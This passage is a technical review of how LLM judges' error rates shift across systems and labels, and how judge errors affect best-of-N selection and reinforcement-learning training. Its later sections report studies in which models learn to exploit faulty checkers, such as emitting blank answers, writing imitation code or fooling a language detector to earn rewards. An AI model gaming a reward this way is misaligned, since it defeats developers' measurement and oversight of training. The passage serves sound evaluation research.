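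Fiedler warns that a similar J on two systems does not prove that they can share error rates. For example, suppose the judge's TPR and FPR are 0.70 and 0.20 on one system, and 0.85 and 0.35 on another. J is 0.50 on both, so comparing J does not reveal the difference. If the second system's true pass rate is 60%, its measured pass rate is 65%, and correcting that with the first system's error rates gives 90%. The developer should therefore compare TPR and FPR separately.

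The changes can be large. In Sun and colleagues' study of computer-use agents, GPT-4o rejected 69% of failures on the full set but only 17% on the hard subset, which is an extreme case. On a stream that resembled the hard subset, with half the tasks completed, GPT-4o would pass 87% of attempts. Correcting this with the full-set rates would give 85%, when the true figure is 50%. Claude Opus 4.8 would pass 50%, corrected to 49%, but this is accurate only because its false passes and false rejections both increased and happened to cancel at this mix. If 80% of the tasks were completed, its corrected rate would be 64%.

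### Evidence on transfer

Gulati and Wunder trained a probe on judges' internal activations, and its AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.27 when they moved it to a different set of mathematics problems. Numerical precision and the answer length limit also changed, so they attribute the fall to the change of protocol as a whole. Testing the probe on the same problems at each precision and length limit would separate the causes.

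The probe may also have learned to track the judge's own opinion rather than objective correctness. The two usually coincide, so the training labels cannot distinguish between them. If so, the probe would fail on exactly the outputs that mislead the judge. Gulati and Wunder say developers must revalidate the score after any change to the model, the data or the inference protocol.

The relative quality of judges that work from a prompt still depends on the test set, even though they have no fitted classifier to go out of date. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, evaluated 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, with about 541,000 judgments in all. According to the abstract, rankings shifted by up to 14 positions between benchmarks. Chance may account for some of that movement, since many of the 21 judges were probably close in quality. *A Tale of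 Two Error Categories* draws a similar lesson from its own tests and calls it a gamble to use a judge from published work without validating it in the new setting.

When a judge's error rates differ between two systems, switching to another judge may not help. In Fiedler's comparison of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. Correcting both systems' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 3 behind by 22 points, when it was actually ahead by 4.8. In Fiedler's simulations, this shared correction was more biased than the raw scores when J was 0.3 on one system and 0.6 on the other.

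The old error rates also stop applying when the judge model or prompt changes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that changing only the rating scale could shift a judge's measured bias by up to 0.93 points when it rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. A change to the judge is easy to check because the developer can run the new judge on outputs that people have already labelled, whereas a new system under test needs new labels.

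### More than one defensible verdict

A labelled set usually gives each output one correct verdict, but for many outputs the instructions allow more than one. For example, a comment may be toxic on one reading of the rules and harmless on another.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of collecting human ratings for items with more than one reasonable rating. Annotators either choose a single rating ("forced choice") or mark every rating they consider reasonable ("response sets"). Across 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models, judges selected using forced-choice labels performed up to 30% worse than those selected using response sets. On a toxicity task, Mistral Small ranked first of the eight judges by response sets but second to last by forced choice. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first by forced choice,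 but its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's when the researchers used response sets.

The cause is that people and models break ties differently. Suppose 60% of raters call a comment toxic when they must choose. It may be that 60% are sure it is toxic and 40% are sure it is not. Or 20% may be sure it is toxic while 80% find both answers reasonable, and half of those choose "toxic". Both cases produce the same forced choices, but in the second, a judge that answers "toxic" contradicts nobody. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the underlying opinions only if the task has an option for every combination of reasonable answers, such as a "maybe" for raters who find both reasonable.

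The percentages depend on response sets being the right standard. The argument for response sets is that whoever uses the judge can decide later how to treat ambiguous cases. A moderator may want to remove anything toxic on some reasonable reading, while a researcher may not.

That decision also changes the judge's error rates, even though the judge's verdicts stay the same. Suppose 20 of the 100 acceptable outputs in the running example are ambiguous, and the judge passes 6 of them at threshold 4. If the developer reclassifies all 20 as unacceptable, the TPR rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the FPR rises from 0.20 to 0.22, and J rises from 0.50 to 0.58.

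### Graders who disagree

Experts can also disagree about quality when the question is clear. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer et al., 2026), a benchmark for German legal reasoning, cites a study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginner-level law exams. German law grades run from 0 to 18, with 4 a pass. The highest and lowest grades for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of grades fell within one point of the answer's mean grade.

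If the grades for each answer follow a bell curve, a range of that size implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Nearly one grader in five would then fail an answer whose average grade is 5, and about 30% of pairs of graders would disagree on whether it passes. A reference label from one grader is therefore weak evidence about such an answer.

Nagl and colleagues compared their judge's scores with human grades on 45 solutions. Three reviewers graded each solution without knowing where it came from. The judge's scores correlated with the human grades at 0.76, and its kappa was 0.60. The researchers also tested six judges using Calderon and colleagues' method for deciding whether a judge can replace a single reviewer. Two judges from different providers passed, but only on solutions written by people. A judge can pass and still be wrong often, because the test compares it with a single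 reviewer, and reviewers in this field differ widely.

Label errors also make the measured TPR and FPR depend on the mix of acceptable and unacceptable outputs. Suppose annotators mislabel a random 10% of outputs in each class, and the judge in the running example has a true TPR of 0.70 and a true FPR of 0.20. In a set where half the outputs are acceptable, its measured rates are 0.65 and 0.25, so J drops from 0.50 to 0.40. In a set of 1,000 where only 100 are acceptable, annotators label 90 good outputs and 90 bad ones as acceptable, so the measured TPR falls to 0.45 and J to 0.24. A developer who compared the two sets would probably conclude that the judge's error rates had not carried over, although only the mix had changed.

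Looking at the outputs on which people agree can help separate the judge's errors from the annotators'. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) groups items by how much the human raters agree. It then compares how closely the judge agrees with the pooled human label to a human baseline, which is how closely a held-out rater agrees with the median of the other raters. On summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo scored significantly below this baseline on every criterion, even on the items with the highest human agreement, so noisy labels cannot explain the whole gap.

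### Labels that surface form predicts

Labels can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested how well simple predictors could reproduce the labels in five public datasets from surface features alone, such as answer length. Given the same pairs of answers that a judge sees, the predictors matched between 55% and 67% of the labels, compared with about half for guessing. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot answers, they matched 67.4% of people's votes.

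A judge could therefore agree with two thirds of those votes without considering whether either answer was right. This does not show that any particular judge works this way, or that the votes are wrong, since longer answers may often be better. But 67% agreement on this set is no evidence of good judgment, so the developer should compare a judge's accuracy with that baseline instead of 50%.

The weakness depends on how the judge receives the outputs, since the same five sets looked sound when the predictors had to assess one answer at a time. Attempts to remove the problem can also reverse it. RewardBench, another public set, required preferred answers to be no longer than the rejected ones, and the shorter answer was then correct in 59.7% of pairs. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would be right at most 40.3% of the time there, though the same preference could help it on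 a set where people favoured long answers.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* cites an audit of 21 judges that found almost no bias towards long answers. It also cites a different dataset on which a rule based only on length reproduced the labels better than a judge did. These findings are compatible because the second is about the labels, not the judge. A developer can check whether length predicts the labels by scoring a length-only rule on the labelled set, and can then look at the judge's accuracy on the cases that the rule gets wrong.

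### Fresh labels

To find out whether a judge's error rates hold for a new system, the developer has to label some of that system's outputs. Arawjo advises drawing them completely at random from the data the judge will grade, with a separate sample for each group under comparison. The developer should tune the judge on other data, because even slightly adjusting the prompt after reading where the judge and the labels disagree makes the judge look better on the labeled outputs than it will on the rest.

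Confirming a change in the error rates takes many labels. Suppose the old TNR of 0.80 was measured on 100 unacceptable outputs, and the true TNR on the new system is 0.65. An 80% chance of detecting this drop requires about 180 unacceptable outputs from the new system. If 60% of its outputs are acceptable, the developer must label about 450 outputs to find that many. The developer could estimate the pass rate to within about 4.5 points from those labels alone, without using the judge. A developer who needs only the pass rate should therefore use the new labels in PPI++, which does not assume that the old error rates still hold.

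A developer who releases whatever passes can sample the passed outputs instead. If 4 of 100 sampled outputs are bad, between about 2% and 10% of all releases are bad. This measures precision directly, without assuming a TPR, FPR or base rate. Estimating how many good outputs the judge rejects would require a second sample, taken from the failed outputs.

Expert labelling takes a lot of time. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary of Jain and colleagues' work by AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, puts the time needed to annotate feedback from five models at about 200 person-hours.

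Since systems keep changing, a single sample also goes out of date. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method in which people check a small, randomised share of the outputs, and the resulting interval stays valid whenever the developer stops the audit. The paper tested the method with human audits of 5% to 15% of outputs, or about 500 to 1,500 labels. Separate tests shifted all the judges' scores upwards, raised the correlation between their errors from 0.16 to 0.82, and reversed what they responded to on about 8% of cases. The intervals remained valid each time because their validity comes from the random audits. More accurate judges only reduce the number of human labels needed. However, as *AltRA-Test* notes, no test based on human labels can detect a bias that the annotators share with the judge.

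## Judges that select answers or train models

In many systems, a judge's verdicts determine what the system produces. A coding assistant may write ten programs and submit the one with the highest score, or a developer may train a model by rewarding the outputs that a judge passes. A false pass then becomes an answer someone receives or a behavior the model learns. The more heavily a system selects, the more its results depend on the few wrong answers with the highest scores, which have little effect on AUROC or J.

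### Rejection sampling

With rejection sampling, a system draws answers to a question one at a time and submits the first whose score reaches the threshold. With best-of-N, it draws N answers and submits the highest-scoring one, breaking ties at random. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* (presented at ICLR 2026) that the accuracy of both methods on a given question depends only on π, the chance that a single answer is correct, and on the judge's ROC curve for answers to that question.

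For rejection sampling, accuracy is the judge's precision with π as the base rate:

accuracy = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

expected samples = 1 / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

If 20% of answers are correct, the judge in the running example gives:

| Threshold | Accuracy | Samples drawn on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (accept anything) | 20% | 1 |
| 2 | 27% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 35% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 47% | 3.3 |
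| 5 | 67% | 8.3 |

J is highest at threshold 4, but threshold 5 gives much better answers. A formula from Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, explains why. They express the shortfall from perfect accuracy in terms of J and the judge's pass rate, and their result can be rearranged as

gain in accuracy = π × (1 − π) × J × expected samples

The gain is 0.16 × 0.50 × 3.3, or 27 points, at threshold 4 and 0.16 × 0.35 × 8.3, or 47 points, at threshold 5. It rises because J falls by less than a third while the number of samples more than doubles.

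This judge cannot do better than 67%, because its scale has nothing above 5. A judge with a finer scale could keep getting stricter, and its TPR and FPR would both shrink towards zero. Accuracy would then depend on the ratio between them, which approaches the slope of the ROC curve at the origin. With m for that slope,

highest possible accuracy = m × π / (m × π + 1 − π)

The running example's slope of 8 again gives 67%. Reaching 90% would take a slope of 36. On a harder question, where only 2% of answers are correct, a slope of 8 gives at most 14%.

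The two judges whose curves cross have the same AUROC of 0.75 but lead to very different accuracy. If the system accepts only the answers that the first judge is certain are correct, it is right 100% of the time and takes an average of 10 samples to find one. The second judge is certain only about wrong answers, and its curve has a slope of 2 at the origin, so the system's accuracy with this judge never exceeds 33%.

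### Best-of-N

With two samples, AUROC is exactly the right measure. Both answers are correct with probability π², and exactly one is correct with probability 2π(1 − π), in which case the judge picks it with a probability equal to its AUROC. So

accuracy of best-of-2 = π² + 2π(1 − π) × AUROC

In the running example, this is 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.814, or 30%. It is 28% for both of the judges with crossing curves.

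For larger N, the system submits a wrong answer when a wrong answer outscores the other N − 1. Write ψ for the share of all answers that fall below a given threshold. Dorner and colleagues add up the chances of this along the ROC curve:

accuracy of best-of-N = 1 − (1 − π) × N × ∫ ψ^(N − 1) dFPR

Raising ψ to a high power leaves only the thresholds where ψ is close to 1, which are the strictest ones. As N grows, the weight therefore moves from the whole curve to its bottom left corner, and best-of-N approaches the same limit as rejection sampling:

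| Samples (average for rejection sampling) | Best-of-N | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 34% |
| 4 | 42% | 49% |
| 8 | 54% | 65% |
| 16 | 62% | 67% (needs only 8.3) |

Rejection sampling does better than best-of-N for the same average number of samples because it stops early when a good answer comes up, which leaves more samples for runs where the first answers are poor. Dorner and colleagues prove that it never does worse if the ROC curve is concave. Best-of-N is more practical in that the system can draw all N answers at once and the number of samples is known beforehand.

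### Why early gains mislead

The gain from the first few samples depends mostly on the top right corner of the ROC curve, where the judge rejects only the worst answers. The limit depends on the bottom left corner, and the shape of one corner is a poor guide to the shape of the other. With the two crossing curves and π at 20%, the second judge is ahead at first, reaching 33% at an average of 1.7 samples while the first judge is at 26%. The second judge then stops improving, and the first overtakes it at 2.5 samples. A developer who tested both with two samples per question would pick the second judge, even though the first is better with ten.

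Accuracy can even fall as N grows. Suppose one answer in a thousand is wrong in a way that earns a higher score than any correct answer. With best-of-10, such an answer turns up 1% of the time, which would be hard to detect in a test. With best-of-5,000, it turns up more than 99% of the time, so nearly every submitted answer is wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that, for a judge with an imperfect limit, results up to any given N are compatible with an eventual accuracy of 0% or 100%. Ruling out dents in the curve rules out such a decline, but how high accuracy could eventually rise remains just as uncertain.

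Their experiments used Qwen and Llama models to answer mathematics questions and to grade the answers from 0 to 10, usually averaging five grades per answer. For a few questions, they collected 1,000 answers each, estimated the ROC curves and predicted the accuracy of both methods. The predictions closely matched the simulated results, but the curves and simulations used the same 1,000 answers. The match is therefore better evidence that the algebra is correct than that a curve from one sample will predict results in another. On one question from GSM8K, best-of-N accuracy was almost the same for every judge up to three samples and then diverged.

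The tests on all of GSM8K and MATH500, a set of harder problems, are more informative. A small Qwen model wrote the answers, and two larger ones judged them. On both sets, rejection sampling did better at low budgets, but best-of-N caught up at higher ones. On GSM8K, the 4-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter judges performed equally well at low budgets but differently at higher ones.

### Strictness with a fixed number of attempts

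Rejection sampling with no limit on attempts always favours the strictest threshold, but most systems have a limit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyses a system that draws N answers, submits a random one of those that pass, and submits nothing if none do. Its chance of submitting a correct answer is

precision × (1 − (1 − pass rate)^N)

For the running example, with 20% of answers correct, this gives:

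| N | No threshold | Threshold 3 | Threshold 4 | Threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **20%** | 17% | 14% | 8% |
| 2 | 20% | **26%** | 24% | 15% |
| 4 | 20% | 32% | **35%** | 27% |
| 16 | 20% | 35% | 47% | **58%** |

With one attempt, any threshold can only discard correct answers. With more attempts, the system can afford to be stricter.

Iyengar found this pattern in real data from a coding agent that attempted 492 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per problem, requiring a score of 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. Iyengar's proposed method estimates the judge's error rates from a small labelled pilot. It used no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more. On average it came within 0.3 points of the best choice in hindsight, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell 2.6 points short. Strictness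 lowers the share solved only because the system submits nothing when no answer passes, so a system that submits its highest-scoring answer instead avoids the loss.

Questions also differ in difficulty, so answers that pass only after several attempts are less likely to be correct. Suppose the running example's judge uses threshold 4, and the generator gets 90% of its answers right on half of the questions and 2% on the other half. Then 75% of the answers that pass on the first attempt are correct, compared with 16% of those that pass only on the fifth, because most of the easy questions already have a passing answer by then. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes this effect in choosing training data for mathematical reasoning. When human experts checked answers that had passed, the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts needed. A developer who gives hard questions more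 attempts should therefore trust the extra passes less than the early ones.

### Matching the judge to the generator

A judge's error rates depend on whose answers it grades. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models as both solvers and judges. They measured a judge's value as its precision minus the solver's own accuracy, which is the most that rejection sampling with that judge can add. Across 144 pairings of solver and judge, this difference predicted the actual gains, and did so better with ten attempts than with three. Judges from a different model family gave the largest gains, and models that judged their own answers gave the smallest. Better solvers were also more likely to pass wrong answers from themselves or from other models in their family.

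Stronger generators also make more convincing mistakes. Iyengar took programs that had passed the original tests for a set of programming problems and checked them with the larger test suites of HumanEval+. The original tests' FPR ranged from 1.5% for programs by Vicuna-7B to 31% for those by GPT-4o, and across 17 models it was very strongly correlated with ability.

A judge that returns scores can pass more wrong answers from a larger model because of where its threshold is set. Iyengar used 19 reward models (models trained to score answers) to compare wrong answers to mathematics problems from Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, that number fell to 9. The reward models gave higher scores to everything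 from the larger model, and a higher threshold corrected for that, but the same correction isn't possible with a pass/fail test suite because it has no threshold.

Shared mistakes limit how much extra judges help. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers in Iyengar's data were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Using the majority vote of nine calls instead of a single call raised the TPR from 0.931 to 0.955 but also raised the FPR from 0.507 to 0.534, so precision fell slightly. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the majority vote rejected more wrong answers and accepted more correct ones, and the share of questions answered correctly rose by up to 4.8 percentage points.

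### Pooled and within-question AUROC

Best-of-N compares answers to the same question, but developers usually calculate AUROC from answers to many questions pooled together. A judge can then get a high AUROC just by giving higher scores to answers to easy questions.

Suppose a test has two questions with 100 answers each. On the easy one 90% of the answers are correct, and on the hard one 10% are. A judge gives every answer to the easy question a 5 and every answer to the hard one a 1. If we pick a random correct answer and a random wrong one, 81% of the time the correct answer is from the easy question and the wrong one is from the hard question, so the judge ranks them correctly. Another 18% of the time both are from the same question and tie. Ties count half, so the pooled AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Within each question all the scores are the same, so the AUROC is 0.50 and best-of-N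 with this judge is no better than a random pick.

This is hard to notice because pooled AUROC includes few of the comparisons that matter, which are those between answers to the same question. With 500 questions and equal numbers of answers to each, they make up at most one pair in 500.

Pooled AUROC can also understate how well a judge ranks answers to the same question. Suppose half the answers to each of two questions are correct. On one question, the judge gives every correct answer a 5 and every wrong answer a 4. On the other, it gives correct answers a 2 and wrong answers a 1. It ranks answers perfectly within each question, but its pooled AUROC is 0.75. This judge is ideal for best-of-N but poor for a release filter that applies one threshold to all questions.

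In Iyengar's coding data the gap was small, with a pooled AUROC of 0.79 and a within-task AUROC of 0.75. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a larger gap, measured with correlations. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the answer with the highest score achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would give over a random choice. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

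Most of the variation in the reference scores (81%) was between prompts, which doesn't help a selector choose among answers to the same prompt. Ties also made selection worse, because GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in two thirds of pairs. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare two answers directly, it captured 61% of the possible improvement, compared with 21% when it scored the answers in the same pairs separately. But in two small tests with four answers per prompt, choosing by direct comparisons did worse than choosing by separate scores.

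The study also found that adding deliberately bad answers raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating similar answers. Recalibrating the scores of five judges raised their overall correlations by about 23% on average but had almost no effect on selection, because it left the order of the answers unchanged. The within-prompt correlation was a better guide to selection. It ranged from 0.23 to 0.70 across the five judges, which captured between 19% and 69% of the possible improvement.

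### Rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers each prompt several times, and a judge gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward for answers to the same prompt, then dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards. GRPO therefore depends as much as best-of-N does on the judge's ability to tell correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

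Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens if the judge makes random errors at fixed rates. A correct answer earns an average reward equal to the TPR, and a wrong one earns the FPR. Correct answers therefore have a higher average advantage than wrong ones by J/s, where s is the standard deviation of the rewards. With the running example's judge at threshold 4 and 20% of answers correct, the average advantage is +0.87 for correct answers and −0.22 for wrong ones. Write p for the share of wrong answers and η for the learning rate. In the simplest version of the model,

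rate of change of p = −η × (J/s) × p² × (1 − p)²

If J is positive, p falls to zero and the model becomes fully accurate, however noisy the judge is. A small positive J only slows this down. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. The ratio J/s also determines how well a judge separates two systems.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and randomly flipping the test verdicts on those programs. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

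| J | FPR | False rejection rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The collapse below zero is striking because a J of −0.1 is only slightly worse than random rewards. Training stopped after two passes through the data, so the experiment does not show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with more training.

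In the two runs with a J of 0.3, the strict judge did better, though by only 1.4 points. Rad and colleagues connect this with their result on late training, but that result favours the lenient judge, which makes no false rejections. The ratio J/s explains the difference better. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, it is 1.56 for the strict judge and 0.68 for the lenient one, so the model should learn faster from the strict judge at first. The lenient judge has the advantage only once most answers are correct.

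Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of judge errors in this kind of training and found that the J result holds only roughly, even for random errors. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when 40% of the questions had flipped rewards (a J of 0.2), compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4. In another study, purely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, although the theory predicts no change. Researchers still disagree about why. One explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test problems before. Many developers also add a penalty for moving far from the original model, and Rad and colleagues show that noise then lowers the final accuracy as well as the speed of learning.

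### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

The main objection to relying on J is that real judges repeat their mistakes. Dorner and colleagues consider a judge whose verdict on a given answer never changes. They prove that as the penalty for moving away from the original model shrinks to zero, the best policy produces the same mix of answers as rejection sampling. With the running example's judge at threshold 4, accuracy would therefore stop at 47%, while Rad and colleagues' model predicts 100%. The predictions differ because Rad and colleagues assume random errors, so any wrong answer passes a fifth of the time and gets a lower reward on average than a correct one. Under Dorner and colleagues' assumption, the same fifth of wrong answers pass every time, and training does nothing to remove them.

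The outcome can be much worse than 47%. Suppose one wrong answer in five is blank, and the judge passes every blank answer, fails every other wrong answer, and fails 30% of correct answers at random. J starts at 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. But a blank answer always earns the reward, while a correct one earns it only 70% of the time, so training favours blank answers. As they spread, the FPR rises towards 1 and J falls towards −0.30. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, 5 of 10 training runs against a language-model judge collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

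*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection by adding errors to a checker for arithmetic problems and training two small models against it. Random errors at moderate rates only delayed learning. When the checker also accepted answers that were close to correct, the FPR rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, and progress stalled because almost every answer earned the reward.

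When the checker passed any answer that contained a particular word, the model's final accuracy depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". A model can begin with "Certainly" and still solve the problem, but to include "python", the models learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number.

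Error rates measured before training did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of close answers that the checker accepted, leaving only those above the correct answer or only those below it. This lowered the initial FPR, and therefore raised J, but training went worse. They suggest that the one-sided errors led the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

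False rejections did much less damage. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first included almost all correct answers. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other model learned to fool the language detector. Both then improved, though later than usual. A checker that rejected every answer on some subject would be more harmful, because the model could not learn anything about that subject.

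These errors were artificial, and models do not exploit every weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete tests for programs inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. The model's accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the false passes did not spread during 800 steps of training. The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

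### How strict a training judge should be

The experiments favour a fairly strict judge for training, because a model can amplify false passes but usually learns to avoid false rejections. However, a stricter judge rejects every answer in more groups, and GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers all receive the same reward. If 20% of answers are correct and the model gives eight per prompt, the judge rejects all eight in 6% of groups at threshold 4 and in 36% at threshold 5. False rejections can also lower the final result when training time is limited. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, correcting a rule-based checker's false rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

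Researchers disagree about whether to choose a training judge by J or by precision. J/s is the better guide if the judge's errors are random. If the judge repeats its errors, precision is more relevant, but it too can fall as the model changes.

A stricter threshold also cannot stop a trick that earns the highest score. If the judge in the running example gave blank answers a 5, those answers would pass at every threshold, and raising the threshold would only remove correct answers that compete with them, so the developer has to change the judge. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, researchers retrained a judge on tricks they had already found, which prevented all eight of the collapses that had occurred with the original. A new search still found phrases that made the retrained judges pass between 9% and 31% of wrong answers.

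Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the faulty checker with a correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct checker on every tenth step meant that most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trick and learned to combine it with correct answers. False passes continued, so the faulty checker's pass rate was still almost useless for measuring accuracy. Developers therefore need fresh labels throughout training.
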